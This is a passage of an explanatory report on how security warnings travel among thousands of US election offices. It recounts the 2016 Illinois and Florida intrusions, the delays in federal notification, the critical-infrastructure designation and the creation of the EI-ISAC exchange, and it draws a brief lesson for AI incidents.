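# Sharing Security Knowledge Across Thousands of Election Offices, and What It Implies for AI Incidents

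## Who runs American elections, and two ways to defend many small offices

Local governments run elections in the United States. A county clerk, or in some states a town or city clerk, handles voter registration, recruits poll workers and oversees the vote in elections from school board to president. State governments write most of the rules, and the federal government offers money, advice and warnings. Foreign interference in the 2016 presidential election showed that news of an attack moved slowly between these levels. Since then, officials have tried to get security knowledge to thousands of local offices, about a third of which have no full-time staff.

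### Who does what

Estimates of the number of election offices vary. The Election Assistance Commission, the small federal agency that helps states administer elections, counts more than 10,000 jurisdictions in *Who is in charge of elections in my state?* (2025). Its survey of the 2024 vote covers only 6,461, according to its *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026). In *Today's Election Administration Landscape* (2025), Gronke, Manson and Shafer, who regularly survey local election officials, put the number of officials at about 8,000, in 3,007 counties and nearly 5,000 towns and cities.

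Michigan accounts for much of the difference between the two lower figures. The state usually answers the federal survey by county, although its 1,520 cities and townships do most of the election work, according to a footnote in the Election Assistance Commission's *The History, Evolution, and Future Directions* (2025). Counting those 1,520 offices instead of Michigan's 83 counties raises the total from 6,461 to 7,898. That is very close to the 7,834 local offices on the sampling list for the survey by Gronke and colleagues, which is described in the Elections & Voting Information Center's *2023 LEO Survey Methodology Report* ("LEO" stands for local election official).

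The higher count goes back at least to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Most Election Jurisdictions Have Small Populations* (2013), which lists 10,072 jurisdictions, including 5,312 townships in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin. The survey researchers find about 3,400 officials in Michigan and Wisconsin together. The remaining 1,900 or so places are probably Minnesota's townships, which the shorter list seems to omit. The survey researchers list only places with an administrator responsible for elections, so about 8,000 is the more useful number for estimating how many people a security warning has to reach.

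Counties run elections in most states, but there are many exceptions. In Illinois, cities and counties can transfer elections from the clerk to a board of commissioners, and Wisconsin divides the work among town, village, city and county clerks, according to the National Association of Counties. In Delaware, a state department conducts the elections and pays almost all of the cost, as the Election Assistance Commission's *Funding Election Administration* (2025) describes. Oklahoma is nearly as centralized. The state buys the voting equipment, trains poll workers and reimburses counties for the salary of their chief election official, but local offices often still have to rent polling places and find ballot boxes.

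Each state has a chief election official above its local offices. This is the secretary of state in most states and the lieutenant governor in Utah and Alaska, while other states have boards that designate someone, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *New Profiles Offer Bird’s-Eye Views of Each State’s Election Laws*. The title is not a reliable guide to the official's power. The Election Assistance Commission describes the role as "oversight or advisory", so counties may have to follow the official's instructions in some states but not in others.

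Federal agencies have even less power. Congress can set national standards, but the Constitution gives the president no part in supervising election administration, according to the Ash Center's *Who's in Charge of Congressional Elections?* No single agency is in charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Role in U.S. Campaigns and Elections* describes duties that several agencies hold under several statutes. The Election Assistance Commission distributes funds and publishes guidance but does not regulate anyone. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) became involved in January 2017, when it designated election systems as critical infrastructure, and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has since taken the lead on security. The designation gave DHS a reason to offer election offices help and give them higher priority for it, but participation is voluntary,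 according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Election Infrastructure Subsector* (2020).

### One very large office and one very small one

Los Angeles County, the largest jurisdiction in the country, has more than 5 million registered voters. Some of the very largest offices employ between 750 and 1,000 people, according to the Elections & Voting Information Center's *The Elections Workforce*. In Michigan, by contrast, every township has a clerk who runs its elections, and the smallest township has 47 residents (Michigan State University, *How many people do I vote for?*). Gronke and colleagues found that in the smallest offices nationwide, the official spends about four hours a week on elections for most of the year and about 20 during an election period. Land records and property titles take up most of the remaining time.

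The township is much closer to the typical case. About 32% of offices have no full-time staff, and 90% have five or fewer. But voters are concentrated in large jurisdictions, where 2% of local officials serve half of all registered voters, while 75% of officials serve only 8.4%. A federal agency could telephone that 2%, about 160 of the 7,834 offices, in a week. It would then have reached the offices that serve half the electorate, with more than 7,600 still to call. A programme can therefore succeed at protecting most votes while failing to protect most offices, or the reverse.

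### Decentralised learning and central direction

There are broadly two ways to defend so many small offices. In decentralised learning, many offices try their own defences and learn from what has worked or failed elsewhere. In central direction, one authority decides what all offices must do, or is the only body able to inform them. For example, an intelligence agency that alone knows about an attack directs events without issuing any orders, by choosing whom to tell.

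Every real system mixes the two. In the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which also created the Election Assistance Commission, Congress required every state to keep a central database of registered voters, but thousands of local offices still handle the registrations. An exchange combines the two approaches by design. It collects reports from its members, removes identifying details or checks the reports, and sends warnings back to all members. Election offices got an exchange in 2018, the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC). Its members supplied the information, and a central staff interpreted it.

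Three arguments that predate the dispute over election security lead to opposing predictions about which approach should work better. Events since 2016 have tested all three.

### Hayek: what the centre cannot know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), a paper on economic planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek asked how a society can use knowledge that no single mind possesses. He separated scientific knowledge, which a panel of well-chosen experts might command best, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamer is about to sail half-empty. Nobody can send this second kind of knowledge to a central board as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on exactly those differences. Hayek concluded that the decision has to rest with the "man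 on the spot".

People tend to overlook Hayek's next point, that the man on the spot cannot decide from local knowledge alone. He also needs some information about the rest of the world, and in a market he gets it from prices. Hayek was impressed by how little each person had to know. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, most of them without learning whether a mine closed or a new use for tin appeared.

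A township clerk knows which poll worker never opens email and which door at the village hall does not lock, but has no advantage over a federal analyst in recognising malicious software. Hayek's own distinction would leave that part to the experts. Election offices also have nothing like a price to spread what each one knows. Prices form as a by-product of trade, whether or not anyone wishes to inform others, whereas a security warning exists only if someone notices an attack and takes the trouble to write it up.

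Survey evidence gives Hayek some support. Gronke and colleagues found that 72% of officials said state legislation since 2022 had affected how they did their work. Only 27% said the changes had improved election administration, while nearly 47% said they had not. When asked how they would spend more money, the largest offices chose buildings, the smallest chose training, and those in the middle leaned towards equipment, so a uniform grant would suit few of them. But these are the opinions of people who have to follow the rules, and they would probably complain about good ones too.

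### Brandeis: the states as laboratories

In 1932, in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law under which nobody could start an ice-making business without a state certificate. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in dissent that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory", now one of the best-known sentences in favour of American federalism. He argued that a state should be free to test this kind of control, without claiming that it would succeed. He thought the obstacles looked insuperable, but noted that people used to say the same about flying.

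The sentence ends with a less often quoted condition, that the state experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Oklahoma's ice regulation easily met that condition, but election security meets it only in part. A county that buys a useless monitoring tool wastes its own money, but if its results website shows false totals on the night of a presidential election, the damage will spread beyond the county.

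States' policy experiments also help only if others study the results with some care. *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf 2002), citing earlier work by political scientists, reports that ten states adopted California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors. Such copying spreads a policy without anyone checking whether it worked.

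### Strumpf: why each office waits for the others

The economist Koleman Strumpf tells the story before raising a more serious objection. A successful experiment is useful to everybody, but the government that runs it pays the whole cost, so each government has a reason to wait for its neighbour to go first.

In Strumpf's model there are two regions and two periods. In each period a region can choose a sure policy, whose payoff everyone knows and which Strumpf sets at zero, or an experimental one, which pays

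π = θ + ε

Here θ is the experiment's lasting worth in that region, which nobody can observe directly, and ε is luck, which changes every period. The correlation ρ measures how well the experiment's worth in one region predicts its worth in the other. A trial in the first period gives both regions evidence about θ, so both can choose better in the second.

Now write V(a, b) for what a region expects to gain in the second period, where a is 1 if the region itself ran a trial in the first period and 0 if it did not, and b is the same for its neighbour. Free-riding follows when

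V(1, 1) − V(0, 1) < V(1, 0) − V(0, 0)

The left side is what a region gains from its own trial when its neighbour is also running one, and the right side is what it gains when the neighbour is not. Strumpf finds that the inequality holds for nearly all parameter values. Because a region gains less from its own trial when its neighbour is running one, the regions usually experiment less than would be best for the two together.

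A central policymaker counts the value of the lesson to both regions. In the model, though, the centre has to impose the same policy on both, which is a bad idea if they differ. As a result, the centre experiments more than the regions do if and only if ρ is above a positive threshold, ρ*, which falls as the number of regions grows.

This result is less damning for American elections than it first appears, even though thousands of offices run them and many do similar work with similar machines (86.4% of jurisdictions used ballot scanners in 2024). Strumpf gives some of the reasons. When several different experiments are available, regions may divide them up without being told to, because each learns more by trying something its neighbour is not trying. The result also assumes that a centre must treat everyone alike. That assumption is defensible, since Strumpf expects regions to resist being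 given the least promising trial, but it doesn't hold when a secretary of state tests a new defence in three counties before ordering it everywhere. Callander and Harstad, two economists who study the same problem, go further. In their model, a central government that harmonises policy at the end can increase the incentive to experiment, because it creates a contest between the districts.

Strumpf also assumes that regions see each other's results without any effort. Election offices mostly do not, since an office that has never found an intruder may have good defences, no attackers, or nobody looking. Offices therefore have to report what happened to them, which creates another free-rider problem. The office that was attacked spends the time and risks embarrassment, while the benefit goes to offices that have not been attacked yet. A clerk with four hours a week for elections has little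 reason to spend one of them informing other offices. This goes beyond what Strumpf proved, but it follows the same logic.

### Four things that can travel

"Information sharing" covers at least four things, and they travel so differently that a system can be excellent at one and hopeless at another.

Indicators are the easiest kind of security knowledge to share. An indicator is a technical trace of an attack, such as an internet address, that others can search for in their own records. It is the closest thing in this field to Hayek's price of tin, because the receiver can act on it without knowing who the attacker is or what happened to the victim, and software can do the searching. According to the Congressional Research Service, the EI-ISAC's analysts used traffic from state and local networks to work out the signatures of attacks, so every government that shared its data improved detection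 for the rest. To use indicators, though, an office needs records and some way of searching them.

A warning that something has happened, or is about to, helps only if someone reads it. The process worked as it should in one case that a CISA official described, when state officials told DHS about possible malicious activity aimed at their election systems, and DHS passed the information on and issued a national alert. But some state and local officials complained that the volume of notices was overwhelming and that they could not always act on them, and some states set up their own systems to digest the material for local offices. The smallest jurisdictions may also be hard to warn by email. The Elections & Voting Information Center gets fewer replies to web-only surveys from them because they are sensibly reluctant to click on links in emails.

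Working practices, such as a routine for checking who has access to the voter database, spread slowly because somebody has to adapt them to each office. A routine that divides a task among five people is no use to a clerk who works alone. A routine may also cost money every year in salaries and licence fees, and many recommendations fail for that reason. Hayek's argument is strongest for working practices, and so is the case for sending a person instead of a document.

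Election offices hardly ever share assessments of their own weaknesses. Some states, localities and suppliers have been unwilling to share details of the vulnerabilities in their systems. Survey researchers at the Elections & Voting Information Center promise confidentiality, but they still describe the elections community as "loathe to admit" shortages of money, technology or staff, and have had to ask about them indirectly. The reluctance is reasonable, because a list of weaknesses is as useful to an attacker as to someone trying to fix them, and it is also useful to a losing candidate. Indicators are meant to be shared widely, but sharing an assessment that way would be harmful, so the office needs one competent reader whom it trusts.

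AI increases the risk to election offices because it makes attacks easier, including the convincing disinformation that Gronke and colleagues already count among the threats to local officials. It can also put one supplier's faults into many offices at once, so a single AI incident may concern thousands of offices that have no routine for telling one another about it. An AI incident here means an event in which an AI system's failure or misuse caused harm or nearly did.

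## The 2016 intrusions and the states that were not told

Illinois keeps its voter rolls in a single state database, and in 2016 residents could apply to register through a website connected to it. On 23 June someone began entering database commands into a field on the site. The attack, called SQL injection after the language of the commands, worked because the site passed whatever visitors typed straight to the database. Nobody at the State Board of Elections noticed for almost three weeks.

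### How Illinois found the intruder

The attack on the Illinois State Board of Elections' voter registration database was slow at first, and staff noticed it only when traffic surged on 12 July 2016. According to the board's *Illinois Voter Registration System Database Breach Report* (2016), the database server's processor usage had jumped to 100% without explanation. The logs showed a flood of malicious queries from the page where applicants check the status of their forms. Programmers fixed the vulnerability that day and took the website and database offline the next. Attempts from the same IP addresses continued to hit the board's firewall five times a second, day and night, until 12 August.

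On 19 July the board notified the state legislature, as a state law on personal data required, and the attorney general's office. The FBI heard of the breach through the attorney general and contacted the board about a week later. The federal investigation was a by-product of notifications the board had made mostly to comply with a privacy law.

The breach was public in Illinois by then. On 21 July the McLean County clerk described it on Facebook, and Miller (2016), in *“Foreign” hack attack on state voter registration site*, reprinted the post on Capitol Fax, a blog about Illinois politics. Estimates of the breach's size vary. The board counted about 90,000 records the attackers had accessed and wrote to nearly 76,000 voters. Later federal accounts put the figure at up to 200,000, and Ferran (2019), in *Voter databases in 2 Florida counties hacked in 2016, governor says*, gave 500,000.

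### Twenty more states

The first warning to other states came from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), an information exchange for state and local governments in general, run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. On 1 August it released a description of the attack with seven suspicious internet addresses. On 18 August the FBI issued a FLASH, its short technical alert to outside organisations. *Targeting Activity Against State Board of Election Systems* (2016), as the alert was titled, added an eighth address and reported that one of the first seven had also turned up in an attempted intrusion in a second state. It listed commands and program names for technicians to look for in server logs, and the FBI asked states to contact their boards of elections and find out whether anything similar had happened there.

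DHS and the MS-ISAC then asked states to search their logs for the listed addresses. Using the states' reports and data from the MS-ISAC's network sensors, they found 20 more states whose networks had connected with at least one of the addresses. This is the best evidence from 2016 that information from an attack on one office can protect others. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) describes this search and is the fullest public account of these events, although the government blacked out much of it and the committee replaced most state names with numbers.

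Illinois and those 20 make up the "21 states" of later headlines, but the number is a poor measure of how many states the attackers targeted. DHS depended almost entirely on states to report scanning, so a state that searched its logs badly, or not at all, could easily be missing from the list. The scan of State 12 lasted less than a second, and DHS had a clear sign of it only because the state reported it. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, had concluded by late August 2016 that the Russians had tried all 50 states, and DHS later decided he was probably right.

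### Addresses for the technicians, Russia for everyone else

Three days before the FBI's alert, Jeh Johnson, then secretary of homeland security, held a conference call with state election officials. He urged them to look after their own security but said he knew of no specific or credible threat to the election system. Johnson later told the committee that he did not think the department knew about the Illinois intrusion at that point. By then the MS-ISAC had been circulating the details for two weeks, and the McLean County clerk's Facebook post was 25 days old. The call also went badly because Johnson raised the idea of designating election systems as critical infrastructure, which some officials saw as a federal takeover.

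On 7 October, DHS and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publicly announced that the intelligence agencies were confident the Russian government had directed recent thefts of emails (DHS and ODNI, 2016). But the agencies did not attribute the attacks on state election systems to Russia until 29 December, seven weeks after the vote. In mid-October the MS-ISAC sent state IT directors more addresses to look for, again without mentioning a foreign government.

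Very few IT directors told election officials about the alerts, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The directors saw a few more suspicious IP addresses among the thousands that probe state networks all the time, and had no reason to give them special attention. Election officials had reason to worry about Russia but did not know that anyone had scanned their own systems. State 17's IT staff received an MS-ISAC notice and did not share it with anyone else in the state government. The FBI had also marked its August alert for people with a direct need to know, which probably discouraged recipients from sharing it.

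A technician could see from the FBI's list which addresses to block but, unlike a buyer looking at the price of tin in Hayek's example, could not judge how much they mattered. In October DHS and the FBI made this worse by deliberately over-reporting, out of what DHS officials called a "duty-to-warn type of attitude". Many of the addresses they sent out had nothing to do with Russia.

DHS officials recalled far more extensive efforts. They cited conference calls with all 50 states in August, September and October, and Daniel said that all but one state had accepted at least a DHS scan of its systems by Election Day. Both accounts may well be accurate, since DHS could have held all three calls and still left most of the election chiefs unaware that the problem concerned them.

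### The hearing and the calls

Many state election officials first learned from the press, or from a Senate hearing on 21 June 2017, that Russia had scanned systems in 21 states. Jeanette Manfra, a senior DHS cybersecurity official, testified there that the owners of the systems in all 21 states knew about the scanning. Senator Angus King asked whether the election officials knew too, and Manfra promised to get back to him. Fortune's *U.S. Officials Say Russian Hackers Targeted 21 States* (2017) reported that she also declined to name the states, citing confidentiality agreements.

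That combination misled people. If DHS had told every victim, officials who had heard nothing could reasonably conclude that their state was not among the 21. Some states said so in press releases, including State 8, whose officials explained that if you were one of the 21, "you would know".

On 22 September 2017, ten months after the election, DHS telephoned the chief election officials of the 21 states. PBS NewsHour's *Hackers targeted election systems in 21 states, federal government says* (2017) reports that for many states this was the first official confirmation. The Illinois board, which had found the intruder itself 14 months earlier, complained in a statement that the call contained no new information (Miller 2017, *Homeland Security confirms Illinois voter registration database was targeted by Russian hackers*). As late as June, the board's director had testified that nobody had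 told Illinois definitively that Russia was responsible, although DHS by then had high confidence that it was.

California's secretary of state, Alex Padilla, was angrier. In TechCentral.ie's *21 US state election systems targeted by Russian hackers*, he said that the June testimony was untrue and that DHS had admitted failing to contact California and "two or three" other states. The National Association of Secretaries of State was milder in its statement (NASS, 2017) but asked why DHS had waited a year. According to WGBH's *10 Months After Election Day, Feds Tell States More About Russian Hacking* (2017), the association also said that DHS had acknowledged having "contacted the wrong people at the state level".

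### Scanning is not access

The secretaries also objected to the phrase "election hacking". Most of the 21 states had experienced scanning, in which a program checks a network for weak points. Samuel Liles, a DHS intelligence official, compared it to somebody walking down the street to see who is home. He said a few attackers rattled the doorknob and fewer still got through the door. In three of the states, the scanning did not hit systems closely tied to elections, and in one the target was an internet domain linked to a public library.

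The committee's findings separate into four levels:

| What the attackers did | Where | How investigators know |
|---|---|---|
| Researched public election web pages, voter ID rules and election software | Probably all 50 states, in alphabetical order | DHS assessment |
| Scanned state networks for weaknesses | 21 states in the first count, probably all 50 | State logs, network sensors, later intelligence |
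| Tried to break in and failed | A small number of states, including State 6 and State 10 | State and DHS accounts of blocked SQL injection |
| Gained access | Illinois's voter database, and county systems in State 2 | State, county and FBI investigations |

The committee saw no evidence that anyone changed votes or registration records, but warned that its view was limited. In a dissent attached to the volume, Senator Ron Wyden gave this finding little weight because DHS had not forensically examined voting machines. His objection is fair for the machines, but there is some independent evidence about registration records. If anyone had tampered with them on any scale, voters would have arrived at the polls to find their names missing from the rolls. States reported no rise in such cases or in provisional ballots, which officials give to people whose eligibility is in doubt.

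### Why the knowledge stalled

Federal investigators normally notify the victim of a computer crime, meaning the owner of the attacked system. In 2016 DHS and the FBI treated the states much like companies, where telling the head of IT amounts to telling the company. But in a state government, the person who runs the network often works in a different department from the chief state election official, who may be elected separately and has to answer for the result. Counties are even more separate. State 13 told the committee that DHS had contacted an affected county but never the state.

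In Nextgov's *DHS* (2017), Manfra said the Department of Homeland Security had been in contact with the system "owners" but could not confirm that all state and local election officials in those states were aware. The department had followed its procedure without anyone checking whether the information reached the people running the election.

Classification caused a different kind of delay. DHS can usually strip the classified parts from an indicator and send the rest to a technician. In 2016 the context stayed secret, though it might have persuaded a technician to alert election officials. Few election officials could receive it either. By August 2018 DHS had given security clearances to 92 officials, against a goal of up to three per state. Even if all 92 had been local officials, about 99% of local officials would still have lacked a clearance. The committee also warned that people who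 get one are often disappointed, since at the "secret" level they see conclusions with little of the reasoning.

DHS had also promised confidentiality. Manfra told the senators that DHS believed "very strongly in protecting the information around that victim", as quoted in NPSTC's *DHS Officials Won’t Name States Affected by 2016 Election Hackers*. When DHS made its calls in September 2017, it still would not publish the list. A spokesman cited the "integrity of investigations and the confidentiality of system owners", according to DW's *21 US states targeted by Russian hackers, no votes changed* (2017).

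Officials also worried that a public warning would itself do damage. Lisa Monaco, the White House homeland security adviser, told the committee that they did not want to "do the Russians' work for them" by spreading panic. Many state officials agreed. Several wanted federal officials to explain the difference between a scan and a hack every time they spoke, and a few would have preferred them to stop talking about it. It is therefore a little unfair to describe the states as open and the federal government as secretive in 2016.

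### Florida, where the county knew and the state did not

The committee's "State 2" experienced all of this at once. Press accounts identified the state as Florida. One account, excerpted by the Election Law Blog, noted that the volume reported four suspected county intrusions, when officials had previously heard of two.

The FBI's alert of 18 August 2016 reached State 2's department of state six days later, through the National Association of Secretaries of State. On 26 August the department forwarded it to the counties and advised them to block the addresses it listed. One organisation, whose name the government blacked out, matched a listed address to a scan of its own system, then found signs of an intrusion and called the FBI. On 30 September the FBI told county election officials on a conference call that someone had probed a system in "County A". Four days later the IT administrator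 of "County B" called the FBI about a possible intrusion there, which included a connection to a server used for poll worker classes. By 14 October the FBI had issued a new alert based on the traces from County B.

Up to this point the system was working rather well. The four-day gap suggests, but does not prove, that the conference call prompted County B to look. The alert shows with more certainty that the FBI could pass on what it had learned from a victim in ten days without naming the victim.

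In August 2016, the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, sent malicious emails to employees of VR Systems, a company whose software many counties use to manage voter rolls, and installed malware on the company's network. In November it sent emails to more than 120 accounts that Florida county election officials used. The attached Word document contained a program that would give the GRU access to the recipient's computer. The Department of Justice published these details in April 2019 in special counsel Robert Mueller's report.

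VR Systems warned its customers not to click on the emails, according to a New York Times story reposted on RallyPoint as *Russian hackers were in a position to alter Florida voter rolls*. At least one person apparently clicked anyway. In June 2017, seven months after the emails, DHS notified the counties of a possible intrusion as part of a notice to 122 targets.

The state's leaders knew none of this. In December 2017 State 2's secretary of state and election director told the committee that there was "never an attack on our systems", and that "I would have known about it personally". County B had contacted the FBI 14 months earlier. DHS seems to have been poorly informed too. On 29 May 2018, almost 20 months after County B's call, the FBI sent it a formal memo about the suspected intrusions in Counties B, C and D.

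The four counties were told before state officials were, but the FBI reported in June 2018 that none had accepted DHS's services. A county may have had good reasons to decline, such as a contractor it preferred. Still, the rule of telling only a system's owner assumes that the owner will act, and a state official who had known could at least have asked whether it had.

Mueller's report covered the matter in one sentence, which said the FBI believed the emails had let the GRU into "at least one" Florida county network. Mueller's office had not verified this because it left the investigation to the FBI. This was news to Florida's top politicians as well as the public, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Mueller Findings Raise Election Hacking Fears in States* (2019), and the politicians demanded a briefing.

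Governor Ron DeSantis and Secretary of State Laurel Lee received a briefing on 10 May 2019. According to News4Jax's *FBI tells DeSantis Russians hacked 2 Florida counties* (2019), the FBI asked the governor to sign a non-disclosure agreement at that meeting. Four days later DeSantis told reporters that hackers had entered voter databases in two counties, that they had manipulated nothing, and that the data was probably public anyway. The agreement prevented him from naming the counties. "I'm not allowed to", he said in the Miami Herald's *DeSantis*, adding that he "would be willing to name it". Ferran reported the FBI's explanation that anyone who receives sensitive or classified information has to sign such an agreement.

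DeSantis then asked Lee to review all 67 counties, according to the League of Women Voters. This was 30 months after the emails went out. For everyone outside the briefing, the disclosure was arguably worse than silence, because voters in all 67 counties now knew that two counties had lost control of their databases, but not which two. Stephanie Murphy, a Florida congresswoman, complained that these "dribs and drabs" were harming voters' faith in the system more than plain information would have.

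### The FBI changes its rule

In January 2020 the FBI announced that it would brief a state's chief election official at or around the same time as it notified a local office of an intrusion. Under the old policy it told only the county, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *FBI Vows To Warn More Election Officials If Discovering A Cyberattack* (2020). StateScoop's *FBI will alert state election chiefs about attacks on local voting systems* reports that secretaries of state had asked for the change.

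Officials did not name Florida when they gave their reasons, but one from the Justice Department came close. According to Route Fifty's *FBI to loop states into local election threats* (2020), the official said the department could not treat a state like a unified company, because a politically accountable person in the state has to sign the certified results and needs to know what might undermine them. The article also reports that the FBI did not promise to tell a state when hackers breached a private supplier whose equipment the state's counties use, and that it left any decision to inform the public or Congress to the states and counties.

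The policy's omission of suppliers is hard to defend after the VR Systems case. An attack on a company that sells to many counties concerns all of them, but the policy left it to the company to tell them. VR Systems warned its customers about the emails, but another supplier might not. In The Hill's *FBI announces new policy to give election officials ‘timely’ notification*, an FBI official said the policy did not stop the bureau from warning others about vulnerabilities or widespread effects.

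### Were the reasons for secrecy good enough?

Protecting intelligence sources is a serious reason for caution, and in 2016 the government was also unsure who the attackers were. In June 2016, for example, an intruder used stolen credentials to get into an election system in State 4. The FBI first told officials that the attack might have come from Russia, but it and DHS later attributed it to criminals. If the government had named Russia in every alert that August, it would have been guessing some of the time.

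But a state's IT director did not need to know who was behind the addresses. A sentence saying that these addresses were unusual and that the chief election official should be told that day would have revealed very little. The October alert also lacked such a sentence, though by then the government had publicly accused Russia of stealing emails.

The best federal reason for confidentiality is victims' trust, because DHS learned most of what it knew from victims. If reporting an intrusion meant appearing in the newspaper, fewer offices would report. The committee accepted this argument in its own work, and withheld the states' names at the request of DHS and some of the states to get more information from them. But keeping an intrusion from the public is different from keeping it from the state's chief election official, and until 2020 the FBI in effect promised victims both. Under the new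 policy, a county clerk who has quarrelled with the secretary of state may hesitate to report an intrusion. That is a drawback of the policy, though nothing in the record shows how often it happens.

Open investigations justify some delay. In August the FBI warned recipients of its alert not to probe the listed addresses because doing so could harm its work, but the alert leaked within days. Fowler and Tucker (2016), in *Concerned about hackers, FBI warns states about election security*, reported that Yahoo News broke the story and others posted the text online. It is unknown whether the leak hurt the investigation. But in Florida, the FBI was still withholding the counties' names in 2019, long after it had shared County B's technical traces with the whole country.

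But the delay made it harder for other offices to investigate. An office that hears of an attack within days can search its logs, as the 20 states did. After a year, the staff who were there may have left. State 15's lead election official took the job after 2016 and could tell the committee little about what had happened. A county whose employee opened the Word document in November 2016 may have had an intruder for seven months without knowing, and its neighbours had no reason to look for the same one.

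The committee concluded that states should stay "firmly in the lead" while federal agencies build better channels to them. There was some progress by early 2018, when DHS had a contact list for each state that included election officials as well as IT staff. State 9 called it "quite a turnaround". Senator Wyden disagreed with the committee's conclusion and argued that Congress should impose mandatory security standards nationwide. He said nobody would send a local sheriff to fight the Russian army, so it made no sense to leave a county IT employee to face Russia's hackers with voluntary offers of help.

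The events of 2016 support Wyden on one point. A binding requirement to check what visitors type into a registration website might have prevented the Illinois breach, which used SQL injection, already a familiar attack. The requirement would not have helped the secretaries of state who found out from a Senate hearing, because in their case the central agencies already had the information and sent it to somebody else.

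## The national exchange for election offices, 2017 to 2024

On 6 January 2017, two weeks before leaving office, Jeh Johnson designated election infrastructure as part of the country's "critical infrastructure", a category that also includes dams, hospitals and the power grid. DHS helps to protect these systems because so much depends on them. The *Statement by Secretary Jeh Johnson on the Designation of Election Infrastructure* (2017) covers voter databases, voting machines, the systems that report results, polling places and the buildings where counties store equipment.

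The designation meant that election offices that wanted federal help with security would get it sooner and could be more candid when they asked. Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act, weaknesses that an operator shares with the federal government are exempt from federal and state freedom-of-information laws. The DHS Office of Inspector General (OIG), the department's internal watchdog, explains this rule in *Progress Made, But Additional Efforts Are Needed to Secure the Election Infrastructure* (2019). Without the exemption, a losing candidate might have obtained a list of a county's weak points through a records request.

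Johnson wrote that the designation did not mean "a federal takeover, regulation, oversight or intrusion", and that DHS would prioritise its help "only for those who request it".

### Why both parties objected

Within three days, NASS (2017) called the decision "legally and historically unprecedented". On 18 February, the secretaries of state passed a resolution against it by voice vote, according to NASS's *States Form Election Cybersecurity Task Force* (2017). The opposition was bipartisan. The association's president, Denise Merrill of Connecticut, was a Democrat, and its president-elect, Connie Lawson of Indiana, was a Republican. In the resolution, NASS also quoted a September 2016 letter in which the leaders of both parties in both houses of Congress promised to oppose any designation that gave the federal government "any degree of control" over running elections.

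The secretaries argued mainly that the Constitution has state legislatures regulate how federal elections take place. They also said that cybersecurity has nothing to do with a storage building, and that states keep spare copies of their voter lists. The point about spare copies was rather weak, because a copy does little for voters who are waiting in line while officials restore it. The secretaries also accused DHS of trying to get into several states' systems, and wanted the department's inspector general to investigate.

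Kay Stimson, the association's spokeswoman, told eWEEK that some members saw the designation as federal encroachment, while others were troubled that its limits were not in writing. Christy McCormick, a member of the Election Assistance Commission, complained in *Statement by Commissioner Christy McCormick* (2017) that the designation's scope was "vast". Alex Padilla of California, who would later be angry about DHS's silence, was more measured. In *Secretary Padilla Responds to DHS Designation of Election Systems as Critical Infrastructure* (2017), he welcomed partnerships but said the decision raised important questions.

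Johnson's statement had set some limits on the first day, but the secretaries passed their resolution anyway. To the extent that they later accepted the designation, they seem to have done so because they saw DHS keep to those limits. Johnson's successor, John Kelly, upheld the designation, so states could decide only whether to take part. Lawson told a panel in 2018 that the two sides were getting along "as well as we can in any forced marriage", according to CyberScoop's *Information sharing on election security is getting better, officials say*. She said election officials had to be at the table to teach DHS how to help them.

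The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later interviewed election officials in eight states for *Election Security* (2020). Officials in five of them said relations with CISA had improved markedly since early 2017, and none said they had worsened. The secretaries' resolution was due to expire in winter 2022, so unless they withdrew it early, the association formally opposed the designation through the years when its members were helping to run what the designation had produced.

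### Who had a vote

DHS also gave the states most of the votes on the Government Coordinating Council, which federal, state and local officials set up in October 2017 to coordinate election security. State and local governments held 24 of the 27 voting seats, the Election Assistance Commission held two and DHS held one. The FBI could attend but not vote. Companies that sell election equipment and services got a separate council in February 2018.

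The government council decided that election offices needed their own exchange and asked the Center for Internet Security, whose MS-ISAC had circulated the Illinois addresses in August 2016, to test the idea. According to EI-ISAC's *2018 Year in Review*, the pilot ran from October 2017 to February 2018 with seven states, including Lawson's Indiana, and two counties. In weekly calls, the participants told the staff what they could use. The staff were used to writing for technicians and had to learn to write for people who run elections. Roughly the same problem had occurred in 2016.

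The EI-ISAC's staff became quite good at explaining security to election officials. Ben Spear, its first head, compared attacks that flood a website with traffic to election night, when everybody tries to load the results page at once. But the only two local offices in the pilot were Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin, and Weber County, Utah. No town or township took part, although towns and cities make up more than half of the country's election offices.

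The council voted for a permanent exchange on 15 February 2018, and the EI-ISAC opened on 7 March. Membership was voluntary, and it was free because DHS paid for the services, according to CISA's *Join the EI-ISAC*. StateScoop reported that CISA cut the funding in 2025.

### One report, out and back

The Congressional Research Service does not name the state whose report to DHS led to a national alert. The case resembles one from October 2018, when Vermont had reportedly told DHS that a Russian internet address was probing its voter database. Spear would not discuss any particular state in StateScoop's *A new interstate election security body is about to face its first major test*, but he explained what his analysts did with such a report. A county's report would have taken much the same route:

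1. Somebody in the office notices something odd. They can phone an operations centre that the Center for Internet Security staffs day and night, forward a suspicious email, or upload a file for analysis. They can also report to DHS, as the state in this example did, and DHS passes what it learns to members through the EI-ISAC.
2. Analysts decide whether the activity is targeted or opportunistic. Many of the addresses that probe a county's network are probing everyone else's too.
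3. If it looks targeted, they compare it with other members' reports and with data from network sensors on state and local systems.
4. If they find a match, or are worried enough without one, they send an alert to members with advice on what to do.
5. Members block the address or search their own records for it. Some states pass the alert on to local offices that never joined.

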